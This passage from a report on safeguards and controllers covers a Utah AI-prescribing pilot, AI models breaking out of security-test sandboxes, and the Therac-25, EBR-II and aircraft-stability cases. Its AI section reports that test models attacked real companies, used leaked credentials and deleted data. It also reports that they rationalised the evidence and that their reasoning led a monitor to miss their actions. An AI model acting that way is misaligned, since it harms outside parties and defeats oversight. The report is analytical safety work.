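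| 3 | Later patients | A 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician |

The short list prevents a class of serious errors because the system cannot prescribe drugs such as opioids or isotretinoin, an acne pill that causes severe birth defects. This protection holds for every policy if separate software rejects any prescription that is not on the list, but it depends on the model following its instructions if the list appears only there.

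Other errors are possible even with harmless creams. The system might mistake a skin cancer for a pimple, choose a cream that the patient is allergic to, or keep a patient on a weak treatment while scars form. A patient might also give false answers about pregnancy or upload someone else's photographs. In several of these cases, the harm comes from something the system fails to do, such as referring the patient to a doctor, and a list of permitted treatments cannot prevent that.

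Physician review is meant to catch such errors, but it becomes weaker at each stage. In stage 2, a patient may use the wrong cream for a week before anyone checks. In stage 3, suppose the system makes the same mistake with five patients in a month and none of them notices anything wrong. The chance that the 10% sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The agreement target is a reasonable test, because a system with a true agreement rate of 90% would reach 95 out of 100 by luck only about 6% of the time. The adverse-event target is a much weaker test. A treatment that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would have about a 90% chance of harming none of the first 100, and a 61% chance of harming none of 500.

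The company cannot loosen the limits by itself, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) restricts it to the services in its approved proposal and requires all parties to sign any amendment. The agreement also bars the company from excluding liability for physical harm in its terms of service, which gives it a financial reason to be careful. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, applicants may propose their own safety benchmarks, but the state has to approve them.

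Utah's earlier pilot, with the company Doctronic, instead limits the AI to renewing prescriptions. It covers 192 drugs for conditions such as diabetes and depression, but the risk is lower because a doctor has already chosen the drug for that patient. Physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In the first five months, the AI's decisions generally matched those of physicians. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* cautions that the sample was small and that the company's own physicians did the reviewing. The state has begun an independent review.

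Nolla's medical adviser hopes to extend its service to patients from the age of 13, and sees promise in treating urinary infections and influenza. An antibiotic for the wrong infection can do more harm than the wrong cream, and a good record with acne would be weak evidence that the expanded service is safe, just as a good record on city streets is weak evidence of safety on freeways.

### Break-ins during security tests

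Driverless cars and prescribing systems operated within limits that someone had checked, but some AI models under test have entered real organisations' systems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. In August the company found a fourth case in test runs that the first search had missed.

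All four incidents happened in exercises from an outside partner, Irregular. Each model's task was to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access and did not specify which systems belonged to the exercise. However, a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open.

| Model | What happened | How it ended |
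|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | The session timed out while the model was preparing another package |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Failed to find the information in its assigned target, then attacked a real company with nearly the same name, copying user data and deleting an account | The model lost access |
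| An internal research model | Lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule, then entered an unrelated organisation's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Disabled its own target by accident, then entered an unrelated organisation's system | It used up its computing allowance |

In July, Anthropic considered the first three cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It changed this view in September. By then it had found that the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and that they pursued the task even when that could cause harm. It found no attempt by the models to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned task.

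The evidence for biased interpretation is clearest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. At one point it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, and then decided that it was in a simulation.

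Other companies found similar cases. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three.

### A missing barrier and a policy that did not make up for it

A closed connection would have protected the outside organisations from all four Claude models, whatever each model had inferred about its situation. Anthropic thinks the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, by Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos, also treats the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as failures of containment. Sophos sells security products, but the facts support McKerchar on the immediate cause.

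Isolation alone would not have been enough in every case that summer. OpenAI's models found a flaw in the barrier around them. In another test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and that model also took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Testers sometimes need to give a model internet access to make an exercise realistic, and protecting outsiders then depends on the model's policy and any monitoring.

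To find out what would have changed the models' behaviour, Anthropic's researchers restarted them from saved points in the incidents and altered what the models read.

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the systems were real | Almost no change in its actions |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems were permitted, just before its next step | Stopped in 90% of replays |
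| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | Evidence that the company was real | Still acted against it in 67%, compared with 69% without the evidence |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | Acted against it in 23%, nearly always only by reading |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note forbidding access | Never acted against it |
| Research model | A working command for abandoning an impossible task | Gave up every time within four turns of losing its target |

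The percentages are rough because the replays began partway through the incidents and another model simulated the replies from outside systems. Still, clear permissions and a way to quit made safe behaviour much more likely, even though neither physically prevented any action. The early version of Opus 4.6 shows why a way to quit matters, because it tried to abandon its task eight times but another misconfiguration had disabled the command.

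The reminder's effect wore off after only a few turns, so it is a poor substitute for a closed network connection. A test can last thousands of turns, and a network barrier stays equally strong throughout.

One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's actions and reasoning after the fact, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. The monitor was therefore not independent of the policy. Other safeguards would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth. Anthropic uses these safeguards on its released models but had left them off for these tests.

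### What an aligned policy would have done

An aligned policy would not have had to be sure that the systems were real. Let p be the chance that a target is real, H the harm of breaking into it and B the benefit of completing the exercise. Continuing makes sense only if

p × H < B

During a replay, researchers asked Mythos 5 for the chance that its target was real, and it answered 5%. At that figure, continuing is justified only if a break-in at a real company does less than 20 times as much harm as a finished test exercise does good, which is very hard to believe. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, the model lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2% instead of stopping. Even then, the harm would have to be less than 50 to 100 times the benefit to justify continuing.

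The better question for Opus 4.7 was whether it had permission, because it knew the company was real but assumed the company had agreed to take part. When researchers asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that it had no permission. An aligned policy would have asked these questions before the attack, as a professional security tester does, and reported that the exercise was broken if nobody could answer. Even without a working way to quit, it could have stopped issuing commands.

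Even a careful, aligned agent could have attacked a real company in good faith if all the evidence had suggested a simulation, since its operators had told it to attack and had misinformed it about the network. Only a constraint or accurate information would have protected outsiders in that case.

Training can make the policy itself safer. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so their rates may overstate how often they would harm a real company.

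Anthropic also said it regrets its choice between two versions of Mythos 5. It trained one version, but not the other, on tasks that reward a model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocks its way. Employees found the version trained without these tasks much more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the tasks probably contributed to the model's unusual behaviour. A closed network connection would have protected outsiders from either version.

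### Enclosures that held

These incidents became public because an enclosure failed or was missing. When an enclosure holds, no one is harmed and usually no one reports it, so a collection of incidents cannot show how often enclosures fail. Anthropic's search partly supplies the missing total. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other cases as severe as those four.

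Many of the models may never have noticed an open connection, so neither figure measures the chance that a model will misuse one. It would be better to divide by the number of runs in which a model discovered that it could reach outside systems. Even a low rate would matter to a company that runs millions of tests.

Failures can also go unreported. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. Companies that have not searched their records may have similar cases. Enclosures that held would be more informative if their operators logged and published escape attempts, as Gui's coding tests did for models that searched a sealed computer for leaked answers.

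### Injuries from industrial robots

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Larry Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths in federal records. Most involved stationary robots, and many of the people struck by a robot were doing maintenance. A fence protects people outside it, but someone repairing the robot has to go inside, where safety depends on switching off the power and keeping it off.

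Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in American reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022. Fifty-four of them involved stationary robots and caused injuries such as amputated fingers and broken bones.

These are counts rather than rates, so they don't show whether fenced or collaborative robots are safer. Dividing by the number of robots would not be enough, because a fenced robot may work for months with nobody in reach, while a collaborative one may work beside a person for the whole shift. A fair comparison would count injuries of each severity per hour that people spend within the robot's reach, including the hours maintenance workers spend inside the fence.

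## Engineering cases of physical safeguards kept, removed or traded away

A physical safeguard protects people only while it stays in place, and owners or designers may remove it because it costs money, slows the machine down or seems unnecessary once the machine has a good controller. The three cases below concern a radiation therapy machine, an experimental nuclear reactor and aircraft that cannot fly without computers. None of them involves a learned policy, so the comparisons with AI are this report's own.

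### The Therac-20 and the Therac-25

A medical linear accelerator uses a beam of electrons to treat tumours. For shallow tumours, magnets spread the beam and the electrons enter the patient directly. For deeper ones, the beam hits a target that produces X-rays, and a metal cone evens them out. The cone absorbs so much radiation that X-ray treatment needs about 100 times the beam current. If this stronger beam comes on without the target and cone in its path, the patient receives a massive overdose.

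Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and a French company built the Therac-20, a radiation therapy machine, by adding a computer to an older machine that could already work without one. The Therac-20 kept the older machine's mechanical interlocks and had separate circuits that monitored the beam. AECL designed the next model, the Therac-25, around the computer and left out some of this hardware. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known massive overdoses by the 11 Therac-25 machines between June 1985 and January 1987. Three of the patients died from the overdose or its complications.

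Two of the overdoses happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in the spring of 1986. Both followed the same sequence:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and moved on to the end of the form. The software began setting the machine's magnets, which takes about eight seconds.
2. Within those eight seconds, the operator went back, changed the entry to "e" for electrons and returned to the end of the form.
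3. One part of the software read the new entry and moved the equipment for electron treatment into place.
4. Another part checked for changes only early in the eight seconds. It missed the correction and left the beam at its X-ray settings.
5. The operator turned on the beam, which was now far too strong and had no target or cone in its path.

The first patient should have received 180 rads but, according to later simulations, received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. The strong beam overwhelmed the dose sensors, so the screen showed an underdose, and the operator pressed the key to continue.

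The Therac-20 had the same software error. One at the University of Chicago had blown fuses since the hospital acquired it, sometimes three times a week when new students were learning to use it. After the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger traced the blown fuses to certain ways of editing the form. The separate circuits had kept the beam from turning on, so the error had never hurt anyone.

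A working interlock can therefore make a defective controller look safe. Suppose the software sets up the wrong beam once in 1,000 treatments and the interlock misses one such error in 10,000. With the interlock, patients receive an overdose once in ten million treatments instead of once in 1,000, so the injury record looks almost the same as it would with perfect software.

The blown fuses were evidence of the error, but nobody had connected them with the software. A filter can hide a learned policy's unsafe behaviour in the same way, so a hospital should count how often its delivery cart's speed filter intervenes before removing it. A low count would still be weak evidence that the policy makes no rare errors. The Tyler centre, for example, had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 before its first accident.

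### Why the missing interlocks were only part of the cause

It is tempting to conclude that the missing interlocks caused the deaths. Leveson and Turner warn that naming a single cause for an accident is usually a serious mistake, and they list four contributing factors:

- AECL had no proper procedure for following up reports of accidents. Its staff told the Tyler physicist that they knew of no earlier overdoses, although the company had already investigated one in Ontario.
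- It trusted the software too much and removed hardware interlocks, so a single software error could injure a patient.
- Its software engineering was apparently poor, with little documentation and little testing of separate parts.
- Its risk estimates were unrealistic. A 1983 analysis gave the computer a one in 100 billion chance of selecting the wrong energy, but apparently considered only hardware failures.

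After the Ontario accident, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the fault. It changed the switch system and claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed an unexplained burn, staff relied on this claim to rule out a malfunction.

Fixing the Tyler error would not have made the software safe. Leveson and Turner wrote that "there is always another software bug," and a different one caused a second overdose at Yakima in January 1987. The software added 1 to a counter each time it ran a setup routine, and skipped a position check whenever the counter was zero. The counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. An operator pressed a button while the counter was at zero, and the beam came on with the equipment in the wrong position.

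AECL eventually added a hardware interlock for the equipment's position and a circuit that stops the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software does. Some hospitals had already installed their own protection, including an interlock in Vancouver that AECL called redundant.

A circuit of this kind would also stop a program written to deliver such a pulse, as long as the program could not alter the circuit. But it would not stop a program that aimed a normal dose at healthy tissue. The Therac-25's errors depended on accidents of timing, whereas a capable agent with a harmful goal could search for a gap in the safeguards.

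Leveson writes in *The Therac-25* (2017) that software still often replaces hardware interlocks in medical devices, aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons. Software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

### Cutting the coolant to a reactor

Engineers at Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), in Idaho, tested a safeguard that needed no controller. Liquid sodium cooled the reactor's core. If the core overheated, its fuel and supporting structures expanded, which let more neutrons escape and slowed the chain reaction. In the chemical engineers' ranking, this is inherent safety.

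Reactivity measures whether a chain reaction is growing (positive), shrinking (negative) or steady (zero). Chang, Mohr and colleagues, in *Plant Inherent Control Testing in EBR-II*, approximate its change, with the control rods held still, as

change in reactivity = A·ΔP + B·Δ(P/F) + C·ΔT

where P is the power, F the flow of sodium and T the temperature of the sodium entering the core. All three coefficients are negative. If the flow drops, P/F rises, because each litre of sodium has to carry away more heat. Reactivity becomes negative and the power falls until the terms balance again.

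On 3 April 1986, engineers cut the power to the coolant pumps of the EBR-II reactor while it was running at 60 megawatts, close to its rated 62.5. The main pumps lost half their speed in about seven seconds and stopped after about 95 (Sumner and Wei, 2012, *Benchmark Specifications and Data Requirements for EBR-II Shutdown Heat Removal Tests*). According to Chang and colleagues, temperatures in the core peaked after about 90 seconds and then fell as the chain reaction died away.

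In the second test, also from full power, the main pumps kept running but engineers stopped the flow that carried heat away to the steam generators. The sodium entering the core grew hotter, and the power fell towards zero. The temperature at the top of the core never rose above its starting value. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) shows how to estimate how much the incoming sodium must warm to bring the power to zero. Going from full power to none adds 0.30 units of reactivity, because the core cools relative to the incoming sodium. Each degree Celsius of warming in that sodium removes about 0.0072 units, so the two effects cancel after a rise of 0.30 / 0.0072, or about 42 °C.

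Planchon and colleagues explain that for the first test, the engineers bypassed the normal automatic shutdowns for loss of flow and added a special backup that would shut the reactor down if the core became too hot. They worked up to the final test through 18 others, starting at 16.7% of full power. In the final tests, the reactor shut down without the backup.

### When thermal expansion is enough

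This result depends on the design, including pumps that slow down gradually. Planchon and colleagues predicted that the metal casing of the hottest fuel would peak at 802 °C, allowing for uncertainty, in a 95-second slowdown from full power, and at 672 °C in a 300-second one. The normal limit for a fault of this kind was 715 °C, so the engineers had to heat fuel samples to justify a higher limit for the 95-second test. If the pumps had stopped much faster at high power, the reactor would have needed an automatic shutdown to stay within its limits.

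The type of fuel also affects the shutdown. EBR-II used metal fuel, which conducts heat well and so runs only moderately hotter than the sodium around it. Oxide fuel conducts heat poorly and is much hotter inside, so it cools more when the power drops. This adds more reactivity, which works against the shutdown.

The formula of Chang and colleagues shows how large the difference can be. At EBR-II, at least 85% of the reactivity change between zero and full power depended on the power-to-flow ratio (P/F), and the rest on power alone. With an 85:15 split and the flow held at a tenth of normal, P/F would settle about 16% above its usual value, and the sodium would heat up by about 118 °C in the core instead of the normal 102 °C. If half of the reactivity change depended on power alone, the rise would be about 185 °C. These are steady values, and the temperature could peak higher before settling.

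Heating can even speed up the reaction. According to a history from Idaho National Laboratory, EBR-I, an earlier reactor at the same site, gained reactivity as it became hotter under certain conditions. In 1955, part of its core melted during a test with the coolant flow stopped and the automatic shutdown disconnected. Evidence from full-scale tests is also limited. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory describes a 1983 test at the French reactor Rapsodie as the first attempt to show that such a reactor could survive a loss of flow without automatic shutdown.

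Thermal expansion kept EBR-II stable if the controller did nothing, but that stability could fail if the controller moved the control rods the wrong way. This is the most important limit for the comparison with AI. Moving a rod can add reactivity, and Planchon and colleagues write that a rod "could easily overpower" the natural feedback. The engineers therefore disconnected the rod motors during the loss-of-flow tests, while keeping the rods' emergency drop available.

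Chang and colleagues proposed also limiting how much reactivity the rods contain, so that no rod movement could raise the power to an unsafe level. The default would then hold under any rod controller, at least for this hazard. Restricting an AI agent's tools, as discussed earlier, serves the same purpose.

The reactor engineers could also cover a whole family of faults with one test, which designers of AI systems can seldom do. Many different faults can stop heat from leaving the reactor, but none is more severe than completely stopping the secondary flow, so the engineers could test that case alone. No single test covers every way that an agent with general-purpose tools could cause harm.

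Planchon and Chang, each with colleagues, suggested that reactors with this natural feedback could have simpler automatic shutdown systems. A proven physical safeguard can thus become a reason to reduce the active protection around it. This may be sensible for the faults the tests covered, but it leaves less protection against other faults. Designers have nonetheless tended to keep the physical safeguard itself. Kotek (2016), in *30th Anniversary of the Experimental Breeder Reactor‑II Heat Removal Tests*, writes that engineers now regard many of these features as requirements for advanced reactors.

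### Aircraft that give up natural stability

An aircraft is statically stable if a small disturbance produces a force that turns it back. Suppose a gust lifts the nose slightly, which increases the lift by ΔL. This extra lift acts at a point called the neutral point. If the neutral point is a distance x behind the centre of gravity, the turning effect is

M = −x·ΔL

where a minus sign means nose down. With x positive, the nose comes back down without any action by the pilot. With x negative, the extra lift pushes the nose up further, which increases the lift again, and the disturbance grows. Fins and tailplanes keep x positive, much like the feathers on a dart.

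Making an aircraft more stable can increase the lift its wing must produce. Suppose the wing's lift acts 0.3 metres behind the centre of gravity and the tail is 6 metres behind it. To keep the nose from dropping, the tail must push down with a force equal to 5% of the wing's lift, so the wing has to carry about 5% more than the aircraft's weight. If designers move the centre of gravity back by 0.6 metres, the tail has to push up and the wing carries about 10% less than before. This change also makes the aircraft less stable, and moving the centre of gravity far enough back makes it unstable. Reducing stability also lets a fighter turn its nose faster, because the airframe resists the turn less.

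Engineers knew about this benefit long before they could use it. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who designed aircraft during the Second World War, told Web of Stories that an unstable aeroplane would have been useful, but that no pilot could have corrected it quickly enough. Suppose a disturbance doubles every quarter of a second. It quadruples before a pilot who needs half a second can react, but grows only 7% before a computer reacts in a fortieth of a second.

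Aircraft designers gave up some stability once electronic controls were fast enough. Aviation Week's *100 Top Technologies* lists the F-16 fighter, which first flew in 1974 with reduced stability for agility; the F-117, an unstable aircraft from 1981 that was flyable only with computer control; and the MD-11 airliner, whose smaller tailplane reduced drag.

### What the flight computer must then do

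An unstable aircraft needs working sensors, computers, power and control surfaces throughout the flight. Several computers in parallel protect it against a random failure in one, but not against a design error that they all share. The control surfaces can also move only so far, so a large enough disturbance will keep growing whatever the computer commands.

Stein (1989), in *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture to control engineers, drew attention to a more general limit that Hendrik Bode had discovered. Let S(ω) be the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω, so that S below 1 means the controller reduces it. For the usual kind of linear feedback,

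∫ ln S(ω) dω = πp

where the integral covers all frequencies from zero up, and p is the rate at which the instability grows. For a stable aircraft the right-hand side is zero, so a controller that reduces some disturbances must amplify others. Instability makes the total positive, which means that there has to be more amplification than reduction.

For a disturbance that doubles every quarter of a second, p is about 2.8 per second and πp about 8.7. Suppose the controls can respond at frequencies up to 40 radians per second (about six cycles a second) and have no effect above that. The average of ln S over this range is then 8.7/40, so the controller must amplify some disturbance by at least 24%. If the controls reached only 10 radians per second, it would have to multiply some disturbance by at least 2.4. No linear control program can avoid this minimum amplification, which is set by the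 airframe and the speed of the hardware. The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, is an extreme case. *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness* notes that the aircraft's shape makes robust feedback control harder to design than for conventional aircraft.

The history of aircraft design supports the idea that better controllers lead designers to remove passive safety. Designers knew the advantage of reducing static stability for decades and acted on it once controllers were good enough. But most airliners are still statically stable, so designers don't always remove passive safety when a better controller allows it.

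Flight computers deal with well-understood forces and a narrow task, and engineers can test them against both before the first flight. A household robot's policy has a much less clearly defined job. In both cases, though, the trade affects every later controller. If a hospital changes the cart's gearing to make it faster because the present policy drives well, every future policy will have to drive at least as well, including in an emergency.

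### Comparing the three cases

| | Therac machines | EBR-II | Relaxed stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the safeguard independent of the controller? | Yes; the Therac-20's circuits could block the beam | Partly; expansion needed no controller, but a control rod could overpower it | Partly; a tail steadies the aircraft by itself, but a pilot can still fly it into the ground |
| Did anyone test the controller without the safeguard? | Yes, mostly as a complete Therac-25, but the tests missed the errors | The tests did the reverse, with the normal loss-of-flow shutdown off and the physical safeguard working | Yes, because an unstable aircraft cannot fly any other way |
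| Who could remove the safeguard? | The manufacturer; hospitals could add protection | Designers, by choosing other fuel or pumps | Designers; loading an aircraft badly can also reduce its stability |
| What did removal gain? | Lower cost | Nothing, as the physical safeguard stayed | Agility, less drag and a smaller tail |

The first row covers two kinds of independence from the controller. All three safeguards could work without it, but only the Therac-20's circuits could also override it. The ability to override matters more for an AI system whose goals may be wrong.

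The EBR-II engineers set the best example for testing. They switched off one layer of protection to find out what the other could do alone, started with mild conditions and kept a backup. AECL, by contrast, learned partly from injuries to patients how its software behaved without the old interlocks. Developers of AI systems could follow the EBR-II approach by running a policy without its filter where it cannot hurt anyone. They could also test the filter against a harmful policy, as suggested earlier.

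In each case, designers made the main decision, but they were not the people most exposed to the risk. Patients in Tyler could not have known that their machine lacked a protection an older one had. The benefits of giving up a safeguard also came sooner and were easier to see than the harms. A manufacturer saves money on every machine it sells without an interlock, but the errors the interlock would have stopped may take years to appear.

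### Why three cases cannot give a frequency

Like the collections of incidents discussed earlier, these three cases can't show how often designers remove safeguards or how often removal causes harm. Leveson bases her statement that software often replaces hardware protection on long experience with accidents, not on a count. Even if three removals picked at random had all led to harm, the true share of harmful removals could be as low as 37% at the 95% confidence level. These three cases were not picked at random, and only one describes injuries after a removal.

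Some safeguards are better removed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof* describes a 1966 reactor accident in which zirconium liners, installed to protect against a meltdown, blocked the coolant and caused a partial one. The operators later restarted the reactor without replacing the missing liners, because engineers had concluded that the accident the liners were meant for was impossible.

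To estimate a frequency, researchers would have to choose design changes before knowing how they turned out, for example from manufacturers' filings with regulators. They could then follow machines that lost a safeguard and similar ones that kept it, and compare injuries per hour of use.
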